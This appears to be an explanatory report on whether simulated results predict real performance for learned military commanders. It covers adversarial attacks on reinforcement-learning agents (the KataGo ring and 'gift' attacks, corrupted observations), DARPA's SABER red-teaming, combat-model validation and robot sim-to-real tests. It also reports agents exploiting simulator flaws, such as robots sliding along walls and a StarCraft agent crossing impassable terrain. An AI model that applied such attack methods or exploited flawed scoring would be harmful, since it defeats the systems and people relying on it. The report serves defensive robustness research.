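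In CookieWorld, an agent presses a button and searches two rooms for the cookie that appears. In SymbolWorld, it sees a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, and has to fetch the matching symbol from the correct room. With 30 percent of the reports corrupted, the agents succeeded 61 percent of the time in CookieWorld and 97 percent in SymbolWorld. With 50 percent corrupted, they succeeded 45 and 93 percent of the time. The same training method and amount of noise produced very different robustness in the two tasks, so a figure from one simulated battle may not apply even to another simulated battle.

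In SymbolWorld, the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time under random noise, and all of its failures came from fetching the wrong symbol. If noise corrupts the one report that names the target, the agent may pursue the wrong target to the end, even if every later report is correct. Random noise seldom hits that report, but an attacker who knows when it comes has to corrupt only that one. Nodari and Cerutti suggest that random noise can stand in for many practical situations, including deliberate attack. Their own SymbolWorld results are evidence against this, because the success rate under random noise would overstate the agent's robustness to a well-timed attack.

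The StarCraft study shows that a commander can win consistently in a clean simulation and lose badly after small changes to its inputs, so its record in untampered games isn't evidence that it would withstand tampering. The study doesn't show how often tampering would succeed in the field, which depends mostly on whether an attacker could get the access that the study assumed.

### A Go player that beats only the champion

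An enemy doesn't need access to the data feed if it can find moves the commander handles badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches, and more visits make it stronger.

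Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. During its training and its own search, it could query KataGo's network to find out how KataGo would respond to a position, but it couldn't see the network's internal values. This is less access than the StarCraft attacker had, and anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has it.

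Training the first adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result is still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

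The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. An officer relying on such an estimate would have had almost no warning.

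Training this second adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

KataGo beats human professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs therefore can't be placed in a single order of strength. Similarly, a ranking of commanders by their results against ordinary opponents in simulation may be accurate and still fail to predict which of them a dedicated enemy would beat in war.

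An inaccurate simulator, a common excuse for failure in the field, cannot explain KataGo's failure, because KataGo trained on the same game it plays in competition, under exact rules. It failed because its training had never included an opponent that played the way the attacker did. A learned commander trained in a perfect combat simulator would still be open to the same kind of failure.

An army might not be able to repeat this attack against a real command system. The adversary needed a frozen copy of its target and a huge number of practice games, so an enemy would have to steal or capture the system, or build a close imitation. An imitation may not be close enough, because the adversary won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

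People were better at transferring the attack to other programs. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to make the ring attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the attack against several top programs. So an enemy might find a weakness in one system and teach its officers to exploit it in another.

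Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A command system could build a similarly misleading record over years of exercises against opponents who fight in the usual way.

### Repairs that new opponents broke

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This is a form of adversarial training, which means including attacks in training so that the agent learns to deal with them. It worked well against the adversary they knew about, which won none of 50 games against one version of KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer programs, and its win rate rose back to 47 percent at 4,096 visits, still using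 a version of the ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, after much more of the same training. The second alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds. Each round trained the defender against the latest adversary, then trained an adversary against the improved defender. The third replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

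All three defences lost to newly trained adversaries. The amount of search makes a large difference, so a win rate means little without it.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits by the program | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
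| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New adversary, ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New adversary, ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from making the recapture it needs. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids.

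Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring, differing in size and in the stones inside. A human who understands the idea can handle all of them about equally well. The programs seemed to learn each variation separately, so they lost to each new one. Changing the network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that always plays a copy of itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistakes.

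The defences did help. The new adversary that beat the nine-round defender 81 percent of the time at 512 visits won only 4 percent of games at 4,096, and further training did not help it. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them over the nine rounds. Even so, the attacker has the advantage, because it needs only one serious weakness that the defender has missed, and training the new adversary took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program it attacked.

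Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be an easy setting in which to build a robust program. The programs are extremely strong, and an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. An enemy in war has far more options and can hide them. But a commander in the field doesn't need to win every time against an opponent with unlimited practice. It may be enough if finding a weakness takes the enemy so much time or so many resources that the system changes first. The Go results give some hope for that more modest aim, at least for programs that search a lot.

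In Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments, the StarCraft commander did not face even this kind of test, because the Red Force never learned. Researchers could freeze the Blue commander and train Red against it in the same simulator. If Red soon learned to win most of its battles, the casualty figures against the fixed Red Force would lose much of their value as evidence of robustness. If Red failed after a serious effort, that would be better evidence of robustness than any of the Army results so far, though still only within one simulator.

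### The limits of robust training

Research on altered observations has run into its own version of the same problem. The goal, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sets it out, is a policy that keeps its total reward high even when something perturbs what the agent observes. For an attacker who makes the worst changes within the budget, it can be written

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \tilde a_t)\right].$$

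Here ν is the attacker's method of altering observations, $\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon$ is the set of methods that stay within the budget, and $\tilde a_t$ is the order the commander gives after seeing the altered picture. The commander plans from that picture, but its tank losses and its reward depend on the true state, $s_t$.

Adversarial training works toward this goal by showing the agent altered observations while it learns. It is hard to choose how strong to make the attack. In reinforcement learning, an attack's effects build up as one bad order leads to a worse position and then to another bad order. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attack that is too strong can make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing, while one that is too weak teaches it little about resisting attacks.

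Another approach tries to prove robustness instead of testing for it. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) belongs to a line of work that calculates a guaranteed minimum level of performance, given a limit on the perturbation. The guarantee covers every adversary within that limit, including those nobody has trained yet, whereas Go programs have to be tested again as new adversaries appear. It does not extend beyond the limit, so a proof for an ε of 0.05 gives no guarantee at 0.08 or against the inflatable tank.

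According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), most existing work concerns attacks on what the agent observes. Attacks can also change the agent's actions. In a command system, this would correspond to someone garbling an order between headquarters and the tank company. One method prepares the agent for such attacks by replacing some of its chosen actions during training with an attacker's.

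Engineers can also add protection after training. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) proposes in-flight safeguards, used alongside robust training or instead of it, to keep small drones clear of each other when satellite navigation becomes unreliable. It is fairly clear what these safeguards must prevent, since two aircraft are either too close or they aren't. A similar rule is harder to write for a commander, who sometimes has good reason to send a unit into danger.

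Dabholkar and colleagues recommend adversarial training and ways to detect tampering for command agents, but they tested neither.

### Attacking real vehicles

DARPA is now funding attacks on real military machines through its SABER programme. The programme's web page, *SABER*, states that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone in field exercises. The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in practice in operational settings.

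The exercises should help show how much the laboratory results depend on the attacker's privileged access. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access, from white-box, in which the attackers know the system's inner workings, down to what it calls hidden-box. If attacks that succeed at the first level mostly fail at the last, the StarCraft study exaggerates the danger from an ordinary enemy. The red team can also attack in more ways than the StarCraft attacker did. Bastian says in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy can attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links as well as the model.

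SABER measures damage with the same ratio as the StarCraft study, performance under attack divided by performance without it. For the ground vehicle, performance means average speed, so an attack that slows it from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour scores 0.5. The ratio is less of a problem here because SABER uses it to grade the attackers, and comparing two attacks on the same vehicle doesn't require judging whether a slow vehicle is more robust than a fast one. The programme combines the ratio with the time and cost of preparing each attack, and aims to make the red team 40 percent more effective by the last of four experiments in each exercise.

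Even thorough results from SABER would leave questions about command unanswered, because the vehicles it tests choose routes and recognise objects, and it excludes language models and cyber attacks on command-and-control nodes. Unlike the StarCraft study, SABER does count damage to the decisions of a human supervising the machine. The red team will learn from one test to the next, but it will have no back-and-forth with the team that runs the vehicles, and improving the vehicles' defences is outside the programme.

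The work has only recently begun. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the government's award notice, records a \$3,888,370 contract awarded to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, \$4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No public results from the exercises are known. Participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so the most useful comparison between laboratory and field attacks may stay classified.

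## Combat models checked against fought battles

Even when nobody attacks it, a learned commander can fail in the field if its simulator gets casualties wrong. Nobody can fight TigerClaw for real, but historians have recorded a few old battles in enough detail for analysts to replay them in a combat model and compare the losses. Most of the models tested this way are older than the Army laboratory's simulators, and many cover much larger battles. The tests still show how far off simulated casualties can be and which parts of combat cause the errors.

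### Lanchester's square law

Many combat models calculate losses with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), Lanchester had air combat in mind and did not believe the equations applied to ground combat. The institute, which collects data on past battles and builds its own combat model, names the Joint Theater Level Simulation as one Pentagon model that uses them for ground combat.

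The best known of the equations, the square law, assumes aimed fire. Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\rho R, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -\beta B.$$

Here $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. The coefficient β is the number of Red soldiers that one Blue soldier puts out of action per unit of time, and ρ is the corresponding rate for Red. It follows that $\beta B^2 - \rho R^2$ stays constant during the battle, so Blue wins if $\beta B^2$ is larger than $\rho R^2$ at the start. Because the law squares numbers but not effectiveness, doubling the size of a force helps as much as making each soldier four times as effective.

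Suppose 100 Blue soldiers fight 120 Red soldiers, with β = 0.015 and ρ = 0.010. Then $\beta B^2$ is 150 and $\rho R^2$ is 144. Blue wins, and the number of survivors is

$$\sqrt{\frac{150 - 144}{0.015}} = 20.$$

If β is 5 percent lower, at 0.01425, Blue's side of the comparison falls to 142.5. Red then wins with about 12 survivors ($\sqrt{1.5 / 0.010}$), and Blue loses everyone.

The error matters this much because the fight is nearly even. If Blue had started with 150 soldiers, the same 5 percent error would have cut its survivors only from 114 to 111. A simulator with slightly wrong coefficients can therefore predict lopsided battles well but close battles very badly, and close battles are where a commander most needs help.

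### How small errors build up

Most simulators run a battle in steps, each starting from the result of the last. An early error can therefore affect everything that follows, even if there are no further errors.

There is a simple limit on how bad this can get. Assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that at every step the simulator's probability for any set of outcomes is off by at most ε. After $t$ steps, its probabilities for the state of the battle are off by at most $t\varepsilon$, and so is the expected reward at that point. Over a battle of $H$ steps, the total can be off by up to

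$$\varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}.$$

Over 100 steps, the highest possible total is 100 points. An ε of 0.001 allows an error of about 5 points, and an ε of 0.01 allows about 50.

This worst case requires all the errors to push the same way and their effects to last until the end. If each error affected only its own step, an ε of 0.01 would cause a drop of at most 1 point instead of 50. In a real battle, reinforcements may replace an unexpected loss, or a commander may notice the trouble and change the plan.

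Still, an ordinary battle can come fairly close. If a force earns 1 point for each step it stays intact, a simulator that leaves out ambushes predicts 100 points over 100 steps. If the real chance of a fatal ambush is 1 percent per step, the true average is about 63. At 0.1 percent, it is about 95.

The limit also grows roughly with the square of the battle's length. Corbett's squad battles could run to 5,000 steps. To guarantee an error of no more than 5 percent of the maximum total over that many steps, the model would have to be accurate to within about 0.00002 at each step. Records of real battles are far too rough to confirm that accuracy, so analysts can't rely on this guarantee for long battles and have to measure the error in the final results instead.

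### Ardennes and Kursk

The square law owes much of its standing to the battle of Iwo Jima. Engel found in 1954 that the law matched the losses there, and according to Stymfal (2022), analysts have widely used it as the default for large modern battles ever since. Other battles were hard to test it against because most records gave only each side's strength at the start and the end. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) point out in *Putting the art before the force* that one battle recorded that way supports several laws equally well.

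Two databases with daily figures changed this. The first covers the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 (the Battle of the Bulge), and the second covers the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, dates them to 1989 and 1996. Researchers used them to compare the square law with the linear law and the log law. The linear law describes unaimed fire into an area, and losses under it depend on the product of both sides' numbers. Under the log law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers.

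Early studies disagreed about which Lanchester law fitted the Ardennes campaign. Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) used ten days of data and favoured the linear law. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) explained the disagreement by showing that many versions fitted about equally well, and none very well, so small differences in method were enough to change which one fitted best.

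The usual measure of fit is R², the share of day-to-day variation in losses that a model accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit. Pincombe and colleagues collect the following results from Lucas and Turkes and from Lucas and Dinges's *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (2004).

| Data | Square law | Linear law | Log law |
|---|---|---|---|
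| Ardennes, numbers of soldiers | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons combined | About 0.3 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |
| Kursk, either measure | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Kursk, only troops fighting that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, split into four phases | About 0.8 | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |

In the last row, the three laws add almost nothing beyond knowing what the troops were trying to do in each phase. The four phases were German attacks on prepared defences, attacks on hasty defences, defence against counterattacks, and withdrawal. Lucas and Dinges also tried a model with no law in it, which predicted each day's losses from the average for that phase, and it also scored 0.8.

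Commanders decide whether to attack, defend or withdraw, and at Kursk that decision explained losses much better than the numbers on each side did. A simulator meant to train commanders can therefore model numbers and weapons very well and still miss most of what a commander controls.

Adding variables can improve the match. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) does this by adding a tactical factor and a shift in time to the square law. But if analysts add terms after seeing the losses, a flexible equation can fit those losses without predicting others. They need another campaign to test its predictions, and few campaigns have daily records.

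### A good fit and bad advice

Lucas and Turkes conclude that the choice of basic law makes little difference, since any of them gives about the same result with the right coefficients. This holds for describing a past battle but not for a learned commander, because the laws reward different behaviour.

In the earlier example of 100 Blue soldiers against 120 Red ones, suppose Blue could fight Red's two halves of 60 one after the other. Under the square law, Blue would finish with 72 survivors instead of 20, because only half of Red would be shooting at any time. A linear law can be tuned so that the head-on battle also leaves Blue with 20 survivors. Blue then loses two soldiers for every three Red soldiers lost, whether Red arrives together or in halves, so it finishes with 20 either way.

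| Blue's plan | Square law | Square law, β 5% lower | Linear law, tuned to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight all of Red at once | Blue wins, 20 left | Red wins, 12 left | Blue wins, 20 left |
| Fight Red's halves in turn | Blue wins, 72 left | Blue wins, 70 left | Blue wins, 20 left |

An agent trained under the square law would learn to split the enemy. A tester who then lowered β by 5 percent would find that the agent loses only two more soldiers, and would call the plan robust. But if real losses follow the linear law, splitting the enemy has no benefit, and any risk Blue took to do it was wasted. The test misses this because it changes only a number inside the model and not the model's form, and we can't tell from the Ardennes and Kursk data which form is right.

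Under the log law, Blue's losses depend only on Blue's numbers and Red's only on Red's. A commander trained under this law with a reward that penalises casualties would learn something worse, which is to send as few soldiers as possible, because a smaller force loses fewer people and the enemy suffers just as much. Pincombe and colleagues found that the Kursk figures gave this law the strongest support. One possible reason they discuss is that commanders send larger forces where they expect heavier fighting, so size and losses rise together in the records even if size doesn't cause the losses. They doubt that this fully explains their result, but it shows a danger for a learner, because a pattern created by past decisions may disappear when an agent makes those decisions differently.

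They also found that on most days at Kursk, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired had no relation to the number of German soldiers in the fight, which is the number all three laws use.

Researchers have already trained agents in simulations that use equations of this type. According to Goecks and colleagues, Lanchester models decided the result of each clash in Boron and Darken's experiment on discounting and the principles of war. One of those principles is mass, the concentration of force. An agent can learn to concentrate its forces from experience in such a simulation, but the equations determine how much concentration helps there.

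### Replaying whole battles

A full combat model also moves units, changes their posture and brings up reserves, so its errors might offset one another. The US Army tested this by running the Ardennes campaign through its Stochastic Concepts Evaluation Model, a simulation of a whole theatre of war. Bauman's *Ardennes campaign simulation* (1997) reports that the model tended to produce more movement, more destroyed weapons and more casualties than the real campaign, so the errors did not cancel out.

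Bauman suggests several repairs, including reducing the rate at which a much stronger attacker destroys tanks. If the model overstates how many tanks such an attacker destroys, a learned commander can earn extra reward by concentrating force in one place, and its replays will look like sound military practice.

Tests of combat models against fought battles are rare. *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (Lawrence, 2019) calls the Army's work with the Ardennes data one of the few real validations done outside The Dupuy Institute. Lawrence runs the institute, so he has an interest in how its work compares with that of others.

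The institute's own model, the TNDM, relies on historical data and is designed to measure human factors as well as weapons. To test it, Lawrence's team collected battalion-sized battles from the First World War, the Second World War and later conflicts. The Dupuy Institute explains that the team ran each battle twice. In the first run, both sides had the same combat effectiveness value, a multiplier for how well a force fights. The team used the result to work out what the value should have been, then ran the battle again with that value.

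*Validating A Combat Model (Part XIII)* (Lawrence, 2019), a reprint of a 1997 article, gives the casualty results after two further adjustments, one for the length of the battle and one for forces that kept fighting regardless of losses. These forces included the Japanese in all seven of their battles. The errors are in percentage points of a force's strength.

| Battles | Attacker's losses within 5 points | Defender's losses within 10 points | Attackers off by more than 10 points | Defenders off by more than 25 points |
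|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 70% | 70% | 2 | 6 |
| Second World War | Almost 75% | Almost 75% | 2 | 5 |
| After 1945 (30 battles) | 60% | About 55% | 7 | 5 |

These are respectable results for a messy subject, and few other models have a public record to compare with them. But a margin of five percentage points is wide when losses are small. In the battle of North Wood I, the attacker lost 9.6 percent of its force, so a prediction of 4.6 or 14.6 percent would have counted as a good fit. The model predicted 20.57 percent. Lawrence prefers points to ratios because predicting 2 percent instead of 1 is a smaller mistake than predicting 20 instead of 10. Measuring error in points makes sense for planning hospital beds, but less sense for choosing between two commanders whose losses differ by a few points.

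The effectiveness values came from the battles' outcomes, so the results also show how well the model describes outcomes the team already knew. A learned commander's simulator has to supply such values before the battle. The fit was worst for the most recent wars, even though the team adjusted 17 of the 30 battles.

### Forecasts before the war

Forecasts published before a war cannot have been adjusted to fit its outcome. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020), a monograph for the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, compares two forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War. The US Third Army expected up to 20,000 American casualties in the first five days of ground fighting. Trevor Dupuy's group, using an early version of the TNDM, forecast 3,337 for the campaign. The actual number was 519, including 102 killed. Dupuy's group came much closer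 than the Army, but its forecast was still more than six times the actual number.

Anderson traces part of the Army's error to the tables its planners used. One table, based mainly on the First World War and the Korean War, gave daily battle losses as a percentage of strength. For a division attacking a fortified zone, it gave 6.3 percent on the first day and 3.2 percent on each later day. For a division of 15,000, that meant 945 casualties on the first day and about 480 on the next. The table distinguished attack from defence and front-line divisions from reserves, but it did not account for the quality of the enemy, so it gave the same loss rates for attacking entrenched Iraqi conscripts as for attacking any other entrenched army.

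The problem remained even though General Schwarzkopf, who commanded the campaign, reportedly ran hundreds of computer wargames in the months before it. Repeating a simulation reduces the effect of chance, but any error in the model recurs in every run. The same is true of the 100 test battles used to calculate the OpSim commander's casualty figures.

Overestimating losses has a cost too. Anderson argues that the high forecast led the Army to give medical support priority over combat power.

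In February 2022, many Western officials and analysts expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days or weeks. Later explanations focus on Ukraine's will and ability to resist and on poor Russian planning and supply, all of which are harder to measure than tank numbers. Most of these forecasts were expert judgements, so they are weak evidence about the equations inside any combat model. But like combat models, they left out factors that are hard to measure. Forecasters overestimated the defender in the 1991 Gulf War and underestimated it in 2022, so no fixed correction for fighting spirit would have helped in both wars.

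### A base of sand

The best-known criticism of military models is *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), written for the research organisation RAND by two people who had built such models. They argued that the Pentagon increasingly depended on combat models but spent little on checking whether they were right. They also complained that military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Some detailed models predicted loss rates far above any in recorded history.

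They complained that ground-combat simulations typically calculated losses in great detail but reduced tactics, strategy and command to stereotypes stored in a database. Judging by history, these were among the main things that decided who won. A simulator built this way is weakest at representing what a learned commander is supposed to learn.

Davis and Blumenthal had already seen people learn the wrong lessons from such models. Some wargames divided the map into large hexagons and gave each one an average terrain, which led officers to believe wrongly that certain regions were impassable. Other officers wrongly concluded that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effects of surprise, speed and attacks on the flank. A reinforcement learner has only the game to learn from, without the years of training and experience that these officers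 could weigh against it.

The Dupuy Institute traces similar complaints about combat models back to 1972 and argued in 2017 that the Pentagon's models still had the same weaknesses. It also wrote that the Pentagon seldom applied its own validation rules rigorously. Model developers dispute parts of this criticism, and the institute corrected its description of how two of the models calculate losses after hearing from their developers. One developer, who had worked on the Army training simulation WARSIM, replied below the article that WARSIM uses hit and kill probabilities instead of Lanchester's equations, and adjusts for training and for time without sleep or food. He considered it good enough for training but did not claim that it could predict.

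Command and confusion remain a gap in combat models. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's Studies and Analysis division, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war is not something "we really know how to incorporate", even for one's own side. Fog of war means the missing, late and mistaken information that commanders have to act on. Niewood suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help. These could make the people in a wargame less predictable, but each persona would be another model to check against real behaviour.

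### Comparing options instead of predicting losses

Defenders of combat models can accept nearly all of this. In their view, analysts use models to compare options and find weaknesses, so it matters little if every casualty figure is too high. Davis and Blumenthal similarly want people to treat models less as "answer machines" and more as ways to explore a problem and set out what is known and uncertain. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (2010), Davis was still arguing, against common practice, that modellers should deal with uncertainty and human factors from the outset.

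A commenter on The Dupuy Institute's article, writing as one of the Army's analysts, said that since 2007 the Army has checked its campaign models by replaying the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a limited test because the invasion was one-sided. In the square-law example, an error that reverses the result of a close battle barely changes the result of a lopsided one.

Combat models are defended as a way to rank options, which is safe when an error affects all the options alike. Davis and Blumenthal describe cases where errors affected the options differently and the models failed to rank them. Analysts who compared divisions by adding up weapon scores always found light infantry poor value, although more detailed studies that included terrain could show it to be very cost-effective for some missions. Air Force and other experts also disagreed over whether the A-10 attack aircraft should be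 the first or the last to go in a round of cuts. The big simulations couldn't settle the disagreement because most or all of them left out known effects of air power, each in its own way.

A learned commander makes this worse because it searches through many plans. Suppose all the plans would lead to the same losses in reality, and the simulator's loss estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A staff that compares three plans and picks the one with the lowest simulated losses will underestimate its losses by about 0.85 units on average. The average underestimate rises to 2.5 units with 100 plans and 3.9 with 10,000. The more plans anyone tries, the more likely it is that the chosen plan ranked first because the simulator underestimated its losses.

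These numbers are only an illustration, because training doesn't pick at random among unrelated plans. They are too optimistic in one way, since random errors are scattered, but a fault such as ground marked impassable that units can cross is present in every battle, and training leads the agent back to it. The historical tests can't show how large the resulting error could be either. Lawrence's typical errors come from battles that human commanders chose to fight, and an agent may choose kinds of battle that no army has fought, where the model could be much less accurate.

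The OpSim commander's tenfold lead over its rule-based rival might be large enough that ordinary errors of the size Lawrence found would shrink it without reversing it. But a fault in the simulation that only the OpSim commander had found could still account for the whole lead.

The defence is stronger when the simulator is used to find weaknesses in a plan. If a learned Red commander discovers a way to beat Blue's plan, officers can study the attack and decide whether it would work on real ground. They lose only the time spent studying it if it wouldn't. But if a learned Blue commander's winning plan depends on a simulator fault that nobody notices, the army loses units when it carries out the plan.

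With little effort, analysts can run the trained commander's plan in a second model that calculates losses differently. In the invented battle, switching to the linear law would have removed all 52 extra survivors that Blue gained by splitting Red, and the staff would have seen that the advantage came from an assumption. A plan that does well in both models deserves more trust, though both may leave out the same things, and Niewood's remark suggests that the fog of war would be one of them.

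## Robots and aircraft tested both in simulation and in the world

Comparing two combat models does not show whether either one matches reality. Robotics researchers can check their simulators directly by running the same policies in a simulator and on a physical robot, then measuring how well the scores agree. They can run hundreds of real trials because a robot arm that drops a block can try again a minute later.

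### Three measures of agreement

Suppose testers score $N$ systems in both settings. System $i$ scores $S_i$ in simulation and $R_i$ in reality. Pearson correlation, written $r$, measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}},$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ are the average scores. It is 1 if the real score always rises in proportion as the simulated score rises, around 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if one score steadily falls as the other rises. Spearman rank correlation, written ρ, applies the same formula to the systems' ranks instead of their scores, so only the order matters.

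Neither measure shows how costly a wrong order would be. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) does, and robotics researchers now often report it alongside $r$. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated robot tests called SIMPLER, is the study that later ones cite for it. The formula is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

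The last factor is 1 if the two systems rank in a different order in simulation than in reality, and 0 if the order is the same. For each system, testers take the largest gap in real scores among its misranked pairs, then average these gaps over all systems. An average of zero means that simulation put every pair in the right order.

Here is an invented example with three robots, scored by the share of attempts that succeed.

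| Robot | Real score | Simulated score | Real rank | Simulated rank | Real gap of worst misranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fir | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hazel | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The numerator of the Pearson correlation is 0.0067 and the denominator is 0.0467, so $r$ is about 0.14. The ranks differ by one place for Elm and Fir and agree for Hazel, so ρ is 0.5. MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. A buyer who trusted the simulator would choose Fir and get a robot that succeeds 20 percentage points less often than Elm.

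All three measures would stay the same if the simulator scored every robot 0.3 lower, so they don't measure whether simulated scores are too high or too low overall. $r$ can also be high when the simulator ranks the wrong robot first. If the real scores were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the simulated ones 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, $r$ would be 0.97, because the third robot's much lower scores dominate the calculation.

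### The robot that slid along walls

Some of the earliest evidence of this kind was discouraging. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, to train nine navigation policies to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three layouts and loaded a 3D scan of each into Habitat. Every policy drove the same five routes three times per layout in both the real and simulated rooms, for a total of 405 runs in each. The real runs took about 40 hours.

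The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18 with settings close to those of that year's public Habitat competition. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success varied widely. A score that also rewarded short routes had a higher correlation, 0.60, but it still put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

One cause was that Habitat let a simulated robot slide along a wall after driving into it, as characters do in many video games. The policies learned to push into obstacles and slide around them, and were scored as if they had taken a straight path through the wall. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. The StarCraft agent that drove armour over impassable ground exploited the same kind of flaw, but nobody could measure how much that flaw distorted a real ranking.

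Kadian and colleagues then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, using eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random error, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.875 for the score that included route length, and the number of misordered pairs fell to five.

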